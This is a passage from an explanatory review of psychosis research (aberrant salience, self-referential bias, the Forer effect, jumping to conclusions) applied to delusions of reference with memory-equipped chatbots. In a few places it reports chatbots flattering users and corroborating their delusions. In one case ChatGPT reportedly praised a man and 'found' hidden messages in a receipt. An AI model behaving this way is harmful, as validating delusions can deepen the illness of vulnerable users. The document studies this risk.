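The most direct behavioural test is the Salience Attribution Test, a computer game in which people win money by pressing a button as soon as a black square appears. Just before the square, they see a picture of an animal or a household object, in red or blue. For one player, blue pictures might pay on 28 of 32 trials and red ones on only 4, while animals and objects each pay on 16 of 32. Nobody tells the players these odds, and afterwards they estimate how often each kind of picture paid.

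A player who rates blue well above red has learned a real difference, which the researchers call adaptive salience. If a player thinks animals paid 60% of the time and objects 45%, that difference isn't real, and the player gets an aberrant salience score of 15 points. The researchers call this score explicit because it comes from what players say. They also calculate an implicit score from how much faster players respond after one kind of irrelevant picture than after the other.

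A group at University College London first gave the test to 20 patients who had recently had their first episode of psychosis. The 13 with current delusions had much higher explicit aberrant salience than the 7 without. This agrees with the theory, but the patients as a whole scored no higher than healthy volunteers, and scores were about as closely related to symptoms such as apathy as to delusions. The group later found higher scores in people at high risk of psychosis than in healthy volunteers. The difference was nearly one standard deviation (d = 0.93), and people with more delusion-like symptoms scored higher, according to *Are persistent delusions in schizophrenia associated with aberrant salience?* (Abboud, Roiser and colleagues, 2016).

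Abboud and colleagues then tested 18 patients whose delusions had persisted despite treatment with at least two antipsychotics. If aberrant salience keeps delusions going, these patients should have had some of the highest scores. Their average explicit score was 10.2 points, compared with 12.5 for 31 healthy volunteers. Their implicit score was higher than the volunteers' in the first half of the game, 34 milliseconds compared with 13, but not in the second half. The early difference is hard to interpret because the patients responded about 100 milliseconds more slowly overall, and slow responses tend to vary more. The score counts a difference in either direction as positive, so random variation alone increases it.

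This result may still be compatible with Kapur's account. A person who has believed something for years has fitted it into everything else they believe, and may no longer need a feeling of significance to sustain it. The patients were also taking drugs that should weaken the feeling. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because it can then be tested fairly only in people with early or untreated symptoms.

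The results conflict even in people without a psychotic disorder. *The association between aberrant salience and psychotic experiences in general population twins* cites two studies that found a link between aberrant salience and mild psychotic experiences, and two with similar designs that did not. Some researchers instead have people listen to white noise and report whether they hear anything meaningful in it.

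### Asking people about the feeling

A questionnaire can cover experiences that a game with coloured pictures leaves out. *The Aberrant Salience Inventory* (Cicero, Kerns and McCarthy, 2010) presents 29 yes-or-no questions based partly on patients' descriptions of how their psychosis began. Respondents say, for example, whether trivial things ever suddenly seem especially important, and whether they sometimes feel they are finding the missing piece of a puzzle.

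On average, 322 American students answered yes to almost 14 of the questions, so a good deal of this is normal, as with ideas of reference. Students who scored higher also tended to score higher on the Referential Thinking Scale (r = 0.41), so either score accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other. Ceballos-Munuera and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.56, in their mixed sample of students and patients, but combining healthy and severely ill people usually strengthens a correlation.

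Similar wording in the two questionnaires may explain part of the connection. The inventory includes a question about whether songs sometimes seem to have an important meaning for the respondent's life, and the Referential Thinking Scale includes the statement "I often wonder if radio DJs play songs just for me". Someone who has been moved by a song at the right moment could say yes to both.

The inventory separates some groups more clearly than others. In a further sample of students, Cicero and colleagues found that 27 with many odd beliefs or perceptions answered yes to 22 questions on average, compared with 11 for 301 students with few. The difference was smaller in a psychiatric hospital, where 36 patients with a history of psychosis averaged 15.2 and 26 other patients averaged 11.5. The patients who had been psychotic scored only slightly higher than ordinary students. Cicero and colleagues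 suspect that patients under-report their symptoms. All 36 were also taking antipsychotics, which should lower their scores if Kapur is right.

The questionnaire and the game may not measure the same thing. In *Aberrant Salience*, Neumann and Linscott (2018) gave both to 30 people with schizophrenia, 33 with anxiety and 30 with no mental disorder. The schizophrenia group scored highest on the questionnaire, followed by the anxiety group. In the game, the schizophrenia group had a higher implicit score than the anxiety group, but not a higher one than the group with no disorder. Earlier research in the general population had found no relationship between the two measures. Researchers who used only the questionnaire to study chatbot users would also risk counting anxiety as a sign of approaching psychosis.

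### Dopamine levels and brain scans

*Hippocampal Hyperactivity as a Druggable Circuit-Level Origin of Aberrant Salience in Schizophrenia* reports that patients with schizophrenia produce more dopamine in the striatum (a region deep in the brain involved in reward and movement), release more of it after taking amphetamine, and have slightly more dopamine receptors. McKenna is more sceptical, because antipsychotics can themselves increase the number of receptors, and most scans of patients who had taken little or no medication found no increase. Earlier treatment might also have affected the amphetamine results.

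Howes and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in 2009 by scanning people at high risk, nearly all of whom had never taken antipsychotics. Dopamine production in the striatum was 6.3% higher on average in the 24 people at risk than in 12 healthy volunteers, and a second sample gave a similar result. The difference was small enough that many of the people at risk probably had normal levels. The increase appeared in the part of the striatum most involved in thinking, whereas Kapur's account suggests it should appear in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward pathway. When the team compared scans of eight people from before and after they became psychotic, production in the striatum as a whole had not risen significantly.

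A normal dopamine scan doesn't rule out Kapur's theory for the patient scanned. Kapur thinks dopamine is disturbed mainly while a person is psychotic, so a scan on another day could miss the disturbance. He also accepts that other brain chemicals may contribute.

Scans of the brain's response to reward are a bigger problem for the theory. In these studies, people see one symbol that means they can win money and another that means they can't. Radua and colleagues combined 23 such studies in a 2015 meta-analysis, which McKenna discusses. In all 23, patients' ventral striatum responded less strongly than usual to the money symbol, although one might expect a stronger response if patients attach too much importance to things. The pooled difference was 0.5 standard deviations on the left side of the brain and 0.7 on the right. Six of the studies looked for a relationship with symptoms such as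 delusions, and their combined results showed none.

The best reply is that patients' response to reward may look weak because of how researchers calculate it. They subtract the brain's activity after the neutral symbol from its activity after the money symbol. Suppose a healthy person's activity is 10 after the money symbol and 2 after the neutral one, a difference of 8. A patient with the same 10 but an exaggerated 5 for the neutral symbol has a difference of only 5, which looks like a weak response to reward. A small study by Murray and colleagues fits this explanation: 13 patients had both a weaker midbrain response to reward errors and a stronger one to neutral errors than 12 healthy people. *Modeling subjective relevance in schizophrenia and its relation to aberrant salience* reports that patients have also shown raised responses to neutral cues in reaction times and skin conductance.

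However, patients who hadn't learned which symbol meant money would also respond to both symbols in much the same way. Slow learning is common in schizophrenia, and the London patients with persistent delusions were much worse than healthy volunteers at judging which pictures paid. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to report the response to neutral symbols on its own, compared with a baseline, in patients who have learned the task.

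### Expectations that are too weak or too strong

Many researchers link delusions to prediction but disagree about what goes wrong. Corlett and others propose that error signals are too strong, so ordinary events keep surprising the person. In a rival account, the person's expectations (called priors) are too strong, so the person sees what they expect even when the evidence is poor. *Neural Correlates of Aberrant Salience and Source Monitoring in Schizophrenia*, a 2021 review, reports conflicting evidence for both.

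The two versions predict that different chatbot replies would be the most troubling. If error signals are too strong, it would be an unexpected reply, such as one that refers to a remark about bees the user has forgotten making. If priors are too strong, it would be a reply that fits what the user already suspects, and it might not matter much whether they remember telling the chatbot the relevant detail. Both versions could be right at different times, because false surprises might lead someone to a new belief that then becomes a strong expectation. Studies would therefore have to record how long each participant has had symptoms and what they already believed.

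### What a recalled detail adds

An accurate personal detail from an unknown source would surprise anyone. If the woman thinks there is a 0.05 chance that a reply will allude to her father, her surprise when one does is 0.95. With a learning rate of 0.2, her expectation rises to 0.24, and the next such reply surprises her somewhat less. She has learned something true, because the chatbot does bring up her father. The engineer in Utah, who knew that his divorce was in the chatbot's memory, might have put the chance of a reply alluding to it at 0.8 and felt a surprise of only 0.2.

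This is ordinary surprise. It should be limited to the chatbot and fade once she has seen the stored note or got used to replies like this. Aberrant salience would persist after the explanation and extend to things unrelated to the chatbot, like the van. One strong reaction to a recalled detail is therefore weak evidence that someone is becoming psychotic. Asking whether they still feel the same after being shown where the detail came from would be more informative.

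On a strict reading of Kapur, chatbot memory may not matter much to how the feeling of importance starts. He proposes that the abnormal dopamine release does not depend on events, so something would have felt important anyway. Memory might then change what a delusion is about, as where a person lives does, without making delusions more common.

Memory could still make ideas of reference more common if the shock of an uncanny reply is a stress that disturbs dopamine further. It could also give a person who can't work out why everything suddenly feels significant an unusually good explanation, because the chatbot does know things about them. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) use Kapur's model to interpret their patient's case. They suggest instead that a chatbot's grandiose and approving replies make the user's thoughts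 seem more important, which wouldn't require memory.

### Predictions nobody has tested

If the model applies to chatbots with memory, a recalled detail should affect users more when they can't see where it came from. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, think this may often be the case. Many people know that an algorithm chooses their social media feed, but a chatbot's conversational manner may make them less aware that software is tailoring its answers to them. A stronger reaction alone would not support the model, because ordinary surprise could also explain it. For the model to hold, hiding the source must affect people prone to psychosis more than others, and must also make unrelated things seem more important to them.

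The effect should also be stronger in early psychosis than in people who have held a delusion for years, and antipsychotics should reduce it. Results from the Salience Attribution Test weakly support the first prediction, since people at risk scored high and patients with persistent delusions did not. A stronger effect during sleep loss is also plausible, but it follows from the model only if lack of sleep disturbs dopamine signalling or makes false surprises harder to dismiss.

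No experiment has tested these ideas with a chatbot that remembers past conversations. Researchers could begin with healthy volunteers who vary in their scores on the Aberrant Salience Inventory. Some would get a reply containing a harmless detail they had mentioned weeks earlier, others the same reply with a link to the old conversation, and the rest a reply with no personal detail. All would then rate how meaningful a set of unrelated pictures seemed. If omitting the link made the reply feel stranger but did not change the picture ratings, even among high scorers, ordinary surprise would be enough to explain the reaction to the reply.

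## Self-referential bias and why an event can seem meant for oneself

An event can feel important without seeming to be about anyone in particular. The woman in the beekeeping example could find the bee on the van oddly beautiful and think no more of it. To have an idea of reference, she also has to judge that the bee concerns her. Self-referential bias is a tendency to judge that ambiguous material is about oneself, and researchers have measured it with sentences and pictures of faces.

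### Is this sentence about me?

Menon and colleagues tested the bias during brain scans in *Exploring the neural correlates of delusions of reference* (2011). Participants read ambiguous sentences and rated whether they felt someone had written each one specifically about them. Each person read 60 sentences, according to Medical Xpress' *Study links brain activity to delusion-like experience* (2012), a press release from the researchers' institute. Twenty contained details the person had given in a screening interview. The other 40 were generic, half of them neutral, such as "he collects CDs", and half emotional, such as "everybody hates her".

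The paper describes 18 patients with schizophrenia and prominent delusions of reference, and 17 healthy volunteers. The press release gives results for 14 patients and 15 volunteers. Both groups were equally likely to accept the personal sentences as about them, but the patients accepted significantly more of the generic ones. The patients also took longer than the volunteers to reject generic sentences.

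The researchers collected personal details in one conversation and put them into text that the person read later, which is roughly what a chatbot's memory does. Participants who took those sentences to be about themselves were right, and the patients responded to them much as the volunteers did. The groups differed in how they responded to sentences that had nothing to do with the reader.

It is less clear why the groups differed. Suppose both accept 19 of the 20 personal sentences, but patients accept 12 of the generic ones and volunteers accept 4. The patients may be worse at telling the two kinds apart, or they may just be more willing to answer yes. That willingness would hardly change their answers to the personal sentences, because almost everyone accepts those anyway. In Bucci and colleagues' experiment with obscured gestures, patients with delusions of communication differed only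 in their willingness to answer yes.

When participants accepted a sentence, the scans showed more activity in regions along the middle of the brain's surface and in deeper areas, including the ventral striatum. The difference in brain activity between accepted and rejected sentences was smaller in patients than in volunteers. Patients with stronger delusions of reference had more activity in the ventral striatum and in the insula, a region involved in emotion and bodily feeling. This fits the theory of Kapur, the study's senior author. But all the patients were taking antipsychotics, and the midline regions are not specific to delusions. *A Functional Neuroimaging Meta-Analysis of Self-Related Processing in Schizophrenia* notes that these regions largely overlap with a network active when healthy people rest and let their minds wander.

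To tell whether the pattern belongs to delusions of reference or to schizophrenia in general, researchers need patients who have the illness without the delusion. *Altered functional connectivity in brain networks underlying self-referential processing* (Larivière, Lavigne and colleagues, 2017) compared 14 patients with current delusions of reference, 13 without and 15 healthy people on a similar task. A network towards the front of the brain's midline was overactive in the patients with the delusions, and its activity rose with the intensity of the delusions across the three groups. Menon also worked on this study, and two of the group sizes match those in the press release, so it may be a new analysis of partly the same people rather than an independent confirmation.

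Healthy people can also feel that an event is meant for them. *Neural correlates of referential/persecutory delusions in schizophrenia* (2022) used a virtual reality journey on the London Underground because earlier research had found that it makes both patients and healthy people feel that the other passengers are referring to them.

### Is that person looking at me?

Researchers can measure the bias in degrees when people judge where a face is looking. *Adaptive sensory coding of gaze direction in schizophrenia* (Palmer, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) reports that healthy people tend to feel looked at when the other person's eyes point within about 3 degrees of them. Several studies have found that people with schizophrenia feel looked at over a wider range. In one study that did not find this, participants reported whether the face was looking "straight ahead", not whether it was looking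 at them. People with schizophrenia may see the direction of gaze accurately and misjudge only whether it is aimed at them.

In their own experiment, Palmer and colleagues showed 22 patients and 25 healthy people a series of faces with eyes turned 25 degrees to one side. After a minute of this, other faces seem to be looking further to the opposite side than they really are. The patients experienced this illusion as strongly as the healthy group, so their visual systems were probably processing gaze normally. The same patients did worse than the healthy group on a test of working out what characters in a story believe.

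Unclear information makes most people more self-referential. In *Gaze processing across psychosis proneness, social anxiety, and autism traits*, Gu, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 106 people aged 18 to 30 whether faces were looking at them. When the picture was clear and the head faced forward, the average participant said yes half the time when the eyes were 4.1 degrees away from a direct gaze. That angle rose to 5.7 degrees when the researchers covered the picture with heavy visual noise, and to 10.1 degrees when the head was turned away. Gu and colleagues suggest that people assume an unclear gaze is meant for them because the opposite mistake is worse. Waving at someone who was looking past you is embarrassing, but missing a hostile stare could be dangerous.

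Participants who were more prone to psychosis did not show a stronger bias, although few of them had many symptoms. Lasagna, Kemp and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence accumulation during self-referential social processing captures social functioning and psychopathology dimensions*, did find a modest association with psychotic symptoms. Their 111 participants were aged 14 to 30, and about two-thirds were recruited because of social difficulties. In their model, a person starts with an expectation, takes in noisy evidence from the face, and answers yes or no once there is enough evidence. In people with more psychotic symptoms, and in those with more social anxiety, the evidence depended less on where the eyes were pointing.

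If people interpret text the way they interpret faces, many ordinary users would assume that a recalled detail with no visible source was meant for them, just as they might assume a blurred face was looking at them. This is an analogy, since all three studies used pictures of eyes.

### Did someone mean it?

A message needs a sender who means something by it, whereas a stare can be accidental. People look for intentions all the time. *Intention Seekers*, a study of belief in conspiracy theories, describes this process as fast and automatic, and says it starts to develop in infancy. *Modeling intentionality in the human brain* reports that people with psychosis see too much intention and have particular difficulty stopping the automatic judgement. It leaves open whether their first impression is unusually strong or they just fail to correct it. People with schizotypal traits also tend to see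 ambiguous actions as deliberate, especially in social situations.

However, Hudon and Stip point out that some people with schizophrenia have the opposite problem and miss intentions that are there. Hajdúk, Pavelková and colleagues (2018), in *Attribution of intentions in patients with schizophrenia spectrum disorders with persecutory delusions*, note that whether patients see too much intention or too little can depend on the level of symptoms. They used short films of moving triangles, a few of which move at random. A viewer who sees one random triangle teasing another is attributing an intention that isn't there.

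The combined evidence is strongest for paranoia. *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, a review of existing meta-analyses, found large differences between people with paranoia and comparison groups in how they interpret things. Results were mixed for attributional biases, which concern whom or what people hold responsible for events. Effects in two meta-analyses ranged from none to medium-to-large, and another found a medium effect in people with persecutory delusions. None of this evidence measures the belief that a text contains a message, and someone who thinks a stranger wishes them harm may not think the stranger is signalling to them.

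A chatbot's reply also gives people much better reason to see an intention than a triangle does, because it answers what they asked in ordinary language. Augustin and colleagues cite research on wording that makes programs seem human, such as phrases that suggest inner states or experiences, and questions in a polite or casual tone. A chatbot can also resemble the user. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 wrote in a style that either matched each participant's personality or reversed it, and concludes that people feel closer to a chatbot that is like them. A user could therefore strongly sense someone behind the reply without any of the biases found in psychosis.

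### Three claims about a personalized reply

The patients who claimed generic sentences were wrong about all of them. Someone who feels that a chatbot with memory is talking about them can be right, because the reply answers their question and uses their details. To say where such a person goes wrong, it helps to separate three claims that the belief may contain:

- **The text concerns me.** This is true if the reply uses something the system has stored about the user.
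- **Someone intends a message by it.** This is false, because no one is using the reply to tell the user something.
- **Events outside the chat belong to the same message.** This is also false, because the chatbot has no connection with them.

The woman in the beekeeping example could come across a reference to her father in other ways. Her horoscope might predict contact from someone in her past. She might see an advertisement for beekeeping gloves after looking up what an old bee smoker is worth. A friend might remark that her father would have liked the candles. The table applies the three claims to each of these and to the business name the chatbot suggested.

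| | Does it concern her? | Does someone intend a message? | Does the bee on the van belong to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horoscope | No more than it concerns everyone with her star sign | Yes, but for all those readers | No |
| Targeted advertisement | Yes, because of her search | Yes, to sell gloves to people with similar searches | No |
| Friend's remark | Yes | Yes, for her alone | No |
| Chatbot's recall | Yes, because of a stored note | No | No |

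A chatbot's recall works much like a targeted advertisement, since in both cases software has matched stored information to a person, but it reads like a remark from a friend. Most people know how to treat an advertisement that seems to match them too closely, and they know that a friend who mentions their father means something by it. When a chatbot mentions her father, a user who relies on the wording will treat the remark as if it came from a friend. She also can't find out whether it had a hidden meaning by asking, as she could with a friend who knows what he meant, because the chatbot's answer is just another generated reply.

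Disputing the "no" about the chatbot's intention, as some people would, gives little support to her belief that the name is a message about her father, or from him. The chatbot's developers did intend it to use stored details, but they wanted useful replies for all their users and had never heard of her father. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can intend anything, but if this one did, it presumably intended to suggest a good name for a candle business.

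The sense that something "concerns me" also comes in degrees. A Danish patient felt that ChatGPT knew them, a feeling that goes beyond the fact that a chatbot has used a detail. Some replies echo a user without referring to them. Augustin and colleagues describe semantic leakage, in which a word in the prompt influences unrelated parts of the answer. When researchers asked GPT-4o to complete "He likes yellow. He works as a…", it made the man a school bus driver. A user who mentions a favourite colour and then asks for a story might find the colour throughout it. The story would reflect something the user had typed, but the model would not be using stored memory or writing about the user.

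The advertisement complicates the last column of the table. If the gloves appear on a news site, then beside a video, then on her phone, those three events are connected, because one company paid for all of them. People who use the internet therefore have good reason to think that separate things on different screens can have a common source. Personal agents add to this, since an agent's text message may well draw on an email she received that morning. The claim about outside events becomes false only for events beyond the software's reach, such as the van, and many users don't know where that reach ends.

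A relative or doctor who tells such a user that the chatbot has no information about them would be wrong, and the user might be able to prove it by opening the list of stored memories. It would be more accurate to agree that the reply used the user's details and then discuss whether anybody meant something by it.

### The Forer effect

A text can also seem personal when it contains nothing about the reader. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and later gave each of them what looked like an individual result. Every student got the same text, which he had compiled largely from an astrology book, and on average they rated its accuracy above 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. The Forer effect, also called the Barnum effect, is the tendency to accept vague descriptions as uniquely true of oneself.

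Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, ran a similar study with AI. Their 238 participants filled in fictitious astrology and personality assessments, played an investment game, and then read invented predictions about how they would behave as investors. Each participant received one prediction attributed to an AI system, one to astrology and one to personality psychology. The predictions were favourable for half the participants and unfavourable for the rest.

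The favourable AI predictions scored about 5.1 out of 7 for validity and about 0.2 points higher for how personalized they seemed. These are estimates for a statistical model's reference group, women with a bachelor's degree. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower than AI on validity, while personality psychology scored about the same as AI. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower on validity whatever their supposed source, which puts the AI ones at about 3.9, close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Flattery therefore mattered more than the AI label. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), which seems to describe the same experiment, links this preference for good news to the Barnum effect.

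People who believed in astrology or held more paranormal beliefs also tended to believe the AI predictions. Validity ratings rose by 0.02 points for each point on the paranormal belief scale, a difference of 1.6 points between the lowest scorer (15) and the highest (95). A more analytical thinking style made no significant difference. Paranormal belief overlaps with the odd beliefs that researchers count as schizotypal, though it isn't a symptom, so some vulnerable users may find such predictions especially convincing.

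Lee and colleagues did not test memory, and none of their predictions contained a fact about the reader. A chatbot with memory can add such facts to vague statements. It might tell the woman that she has her father's patience and is stronger than she thinks. The mention of her father comes from a stored note, and the rest would suit almost anyone. The real detail might make the vague part seem more accurate, as if the chatbot had inferred her character from its notes. Researchers could test this by giving people the same vague profile with and without one fact about them.

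### Feeds, tweets and other earlier cases

Recommendation feeds already combine vague wording with real personal data. In 2022, Cotter and colleagues described how people on TikTok interpret the videos the app recommends. Some creators tell viewers that the video has reached them for a reason, and some viewers find a revelation about their own lives in it. They may believe that the universe or another higher power is working through the algorithm. Cotter and colleagues call this "algorithmic conspirituality", from conspiracy and spirituality, and study it as part of internet culture, not as an illness.

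Such a viewer is partly right as well. The app did choose the video for them based on what they had watched before, so someone who has been watching videos about grief is likely to get one about a lost parent. The creator did intend a message, though for anyone who saw the video. The students in Qatar who came across something online by chance and took it as a comfort from God had come to a similar conclusion.

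In these examples, people take feeds as messages too, apparently without needing a conversation. This doesn't fit well with the view that feeds suggest surveillance while chatbots suggest messages. Augustin and colleagues place the technologies on a scale of increasing personalization. A static website is the same for everybody, a feed selects existing material for each user, and a chatbot writes new text for each exchange. If personalization mattered most, ideas of reference should become more common along this scale, but nobody seems to have compared the rates.

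Psychiatrists have also described delusions of reference about social media. In 2014, Kalbitzer and colleagues in Berlin reported the case of a 31-year-old woman who had been spending hours a day on Twitter and neglecting sleep and meals. She came to believe that other users' tweets contained symbolic messages for her. Over the following weeks, she began to see similar symbols away from the screen and concluded that some organization must be behind them.

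### From the chat to the world

As in the beekeeping example, the woman in Berlin went from seeing messages on a screen to seeing signs in the street. Her case shows that this can happen after heavy use of an online service, but not that Twitter caused it, because a developing psychosis would also have spread from one part of her life to another. The tweets were public and nobody had personalized them for her, so the spread did not require accurate personal details.

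Menon and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a controlled test of whether accurate personal references make other material seem personal too, because it mixed sentences about the participant with generic ones. The healthy volunteers mostly rejected the generic sentences, so 20 accurate references in one sitting did not have a strong effect of this kind on people without psychosis. The patients claimed more of the generic sentences, but they might have claimed just as many if there had been no personal ones. Showing some patients only generic sentences would test whether the personal ones made a difference.

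Sometimes the chatbot itself makes the connection with the outside world. Augustin and colleagues cite press reports of a man who asked ChatGPT to search a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. It praised his eye and reportedly found references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. He must have suspected the receipt already, but the reply tied it to people in his own life, which his suspicion alone may not have done. A connection made in the chat is better documented than one the user makes alone, because the conversation leaves a record. But it also depends on the user bringing the object into the chat, and the user in the beekeeping example does not show the chatbot a photograph of the van.

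The van and the business name can only be part of the same message if something arranged both. The chatbot can't be the sender, because it has no control over what people paint on vans. The woman has to imagine a more powerful sender, such as her father's spirit. The Berlin patient imagined an organization, and some TikTok users imagine the universe.

This limits what explaining the software can achieve. The woman may look up the stored note about the bees, accept that the software used it, and still believe that her father made it come up on that particular day. Nothing she has learned about how the chatbot works contradicts that belief. People with religious beliefs often reason this way about ordinary events without being ill, so the reasoning alone doesn't mean she is psychotic.

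The van may also have been parked on her street for months before the conversation about bees led her to notice it. Anyone is more likely to spot a bee after talking about bees, just as people who are thinking of buying a certain car start to see it everywhere. This simpler explanation requires neither a bias towards oneself nor a disturbance of dopamine.

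## Jumping to conclusions and how many coincidences it takes to convince someone

By the end of the invented case, three coincidences have convinced the woman that her father is trying to reach her. They are the business name with a bee in it, the bee on the van and a headline about hives. Many psychologists think that people with delusions tend to jump to conclusions, which means deciding with confidence after unusually little evidence. Since the late 1980s, psychologists have measured this tendency mainly with tasks that use coloured beads.

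### The beads task

A researcher shows a participant two jars, one with 85 red beads and 15 blue, the other with 15 red and 85 blue. The researcher hides the jars and then produces beads one at a time, all supposedly from the same jar, until the participant decides which jar it is. By the usual definition, someone who decides after one or two beads has jumped to a conclusion. Huq, Garety and Hemsley introduced the task to research on delusions in 1988, and some later versions use fish from two lakes. The task is unrelated to the content of participants' delusions, so if people with delusions still decide early, their reasoning may be unusual in general, not just about their delusion.

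How early is too early depends on the jars. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. A red bead has a probability of 0.85 if it comes from the mostly red jar and 0.15 if it comes from the other, so the ratio is 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. The rule for updating a belief is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are the odds before the observation and the posterior odds are those after it. The two jars start at 1 to 1. After two red beads the odds are 5.7 × 5.7, or about 32 to 1, which is a probability of 0.97 for the mostly red jar. If the jars are 60:40, each red bead has a ratio of only 1.5, and two of them give a probability of 0.69. It would take nine red beads in a row to get back to 0.97.

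A participant who stops after two red beads with 85:15 jars will be right 97 times in 100. With 60:40 jars, the same decision is much closer to a guess. Baker, Konova and colleagues (2019) used real money in *A distinct inferential mechanism for delusions in schizophrenia*, so we can calculate when stopping is sensible. Participants started each round with $30, paid 30 cents for every bead and lost $15 if they named the wrong jar. After two beads of the same colour with 90:10 jars, the chance of being wrong is about 1.2%, so answering immediately loses 18 cents on average, less than the 30 cents a third bead costs. Both patients and healthy volunteers tended to draw more beads than the strategy that would have earned them the most.

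### What the meta-analyses found

*Psychosis, Delusions and the “Jumping to Conclusions” Reasoning Bias* (Dudley, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) combined 55 studies of the task. On average, people with psychosis decided 1.4 beads earlier than healthy people, a difference of about half a standard deviation (g = −0.53). They also decided earlier than people with other mental health problems (g = −0.58), so mental illness alone does not seem to produce the bias. In the studies that counted very early decisions, 48% of people with psychosis and 29% of healthy people decided after one or two beads. When Dudley and colleagues compared the groups study by study, the odds of such a decision were nearly four times as high for people with psychosis.

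The link with delusions themselves was weaker. Among people with psychosis, those with current delusions decided only 0.6 beads earlier than those without (g = −0.29). People who decided very early had higher odds of having delusions, by a factor of 1.52 according to the paper's summary and 1.81 according to its table of results. People with more severe delusions decided slightly earlier (r = −0.10), but this could be due to chance. About half the patients did not jump to conclusions, while more than a quarter of the healthy participants did. Dudley and colleagues conclude that the bias is neither necessary nor sufficient for delusions, although it may contribute to them.

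Mclean, Mattiske and Balzan (2017), in *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions*, divided the patients more narrowly. Among patients with schizophrenia, those with current delusions jumped to conclusions more than those without, who did so no more than healthy people. Deluded patients with other illnesses had the bias as strongly as deluded patients with schizophrenia. This ties the bias closely to delusions but makes it harder to say which causes which. If people have the bias only while they are deluded, the delusions might be causing it. Dudley and colleagues lean instead towards the view that haste is a lasting trait that makes delusions more likely.

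The chatbot hypothesis is mostly about people who do not have delusions yet, and the evidence linking jumping to conclusions with delusion-like ideas in these people is poor. In a 2015 analysis of 1,754 people from the general population, Ross and colleagues found that those with more delusion-like ideas decided slightly earlier (r = −0.10), a correlation that accounts for 1% of the variation. *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025) combined 42 studies with 7,604 participants and found no meaningful relationship overall or within any group, though people with current delusions were still hastier than the general population. Either the bias has little to do with delusion-like ideas, or the tasks measure the bias badly or the questionnaires measure the ideas badly.

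Researchers would learn more by testing healthy people and following them for years, but Dudley and colleagues knew of no study that had done so. Rauschenberg, Reininghaus and colleagues (2021), in *The jumping to conclusions reasoning bias as a cognitive factor*, have since used data from NEMESIS-2, a large Dutch population survey, to argue that the bias contributes to psychosis getting worse and lasting longer. Researchers have also tested the bias's role by training patients to gather more information. In three experiments, this training reduced both their haste and the severity of their delusions. One of these experiments also checked whether becoming less hasty explained the improvement, and found no evidence that it did.

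Augustin and colleagues suggest that in people who already have a psychotic illness, jumping to conclusions may lower the threshold for AI-associated delusions, which are fixed false beliefs that develop or grow during sustained chatbot use. They doubt that models of schizophrenia fit previously healthy users, in whom they think ordinary confirmation bias or openness to social influence may matter more.

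### Whether the task measures haste

People may answer early for reasons unrelated to how they weigh evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that most versions of the task pay nothing for a correct answer, so a bored participant can save time by guessing. They also cite studies in which people drew fewer beads because they felt rushed, misunderstood the instructions or had cognitive difficulties, which are common in schizophrenia. According to *Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions*, the bias is associated with a smaller working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds. In *Jumping to the wrong conclusions?*, Jolley, Thompson and colleagues (2014) gave three reasoning tasks to 204 people with psychosis and measured their IQ, because people can reach false conclusions for reasons other than a lack of data.

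Dudley and colleagues found some evidence against the objection that people with psychosis decide early because they misunderstand the task. If that were the reason, practice should bring them closer to healthy people. But in studies with practice or repeated trials, their odds of a very early decision were 6.7 times those of healthy people, compared with 3.0 times in studies without either. Practice made no significant difference to the average number of beads drawn, so only one of the two measures counts against the objection.

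General cognitive ability is harder to rule out as an explanation. The best evidence against it is that patients without current delusions in McLean and colleagues' analysis were no hastier than healthy people, even though they had the same diagnosis as the deluded patients and presumably many of the same cognitive difficulties. *Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions* adds that the bias appears in people who are highly convinced of a delusion but not in people just as convinced of an anxious belief.

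### Early beliefs that count for too much

Baker and colleagues tried to rule out the other explanations. They tested participants' understanding and excluded six people who had misunderstood the rules, which left 24 patients with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder, 11 of whom were not taking antipsychotics, and 21 healthy volunteers. They kept all the beads drawn so far on the screen so that nobody had to remember them, and they made the session last at least 30 minutes however quickly people answered.

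In this version, patients with more severe delusions drew more beads. As the jars became harder to tell apart, they increased their draws more steeply than other patients did (r = 0.51), and they were also right more often with 60:40 jars. Patients with few or no delusions decided more hastily, drawing fewer beads than the healthy volunteers. Low income and social position largely accounted for the remaining difference between patients and volunteers.

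Participants also said before each draw how likely they thought each jar was, so Baker and colleagues could see how their beliefs changed. They fitted a modified version of the updating rule, which in simplified form is

new belief = w × old belief + v × evidence from the new bead

Belief here is the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication in the original rule into addition. The correct value of both w and v is 1. A higher w gives more weight to what the person already believes. Patients with more severe delusions tended to have a higher w (r = 0.46).

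For example, if the jars are 60:40 and the first three beads are green, green and blue, someone who follows the rule correctly puts the probability of the mostly green jar at 0.69 after the second bead and 0.60 after the third. Someone with a w of 1.3 goes from 0.72 to 0.69. The blue bead barely changes their estimate, so if the jar is the mostly blue one, they will need more beads to find out.

This seems to resemble delusion more than haste does, since the main feature of a delusion is that evidence fails to change it. It also fits the finding in *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics* that inflexible thinking had a medium-to-large association with how convinced people were of their delusions, but only a small one with how much the delusions distressed them. However, some of the studies behind this finding measured inflexibility by asking patients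 about the delusion itself, which exaggerates the link.

McLean and colleagues found that deluded patients were the quickest to decide, whereas Baker and colleagues found that they waited the longest. The order of the beads may explain part of this conflict. If people give early beliefs too much weight, misleading first beads will slow them down, but first beads that all point the same way could make them certain sooner. Baker and colleagues studied only 24 patients, too few to overturn dozens of earlier studies. Those patients also already had a psychotic disorder, so over-weighted early beliefs might keep a delusion going without having started it.

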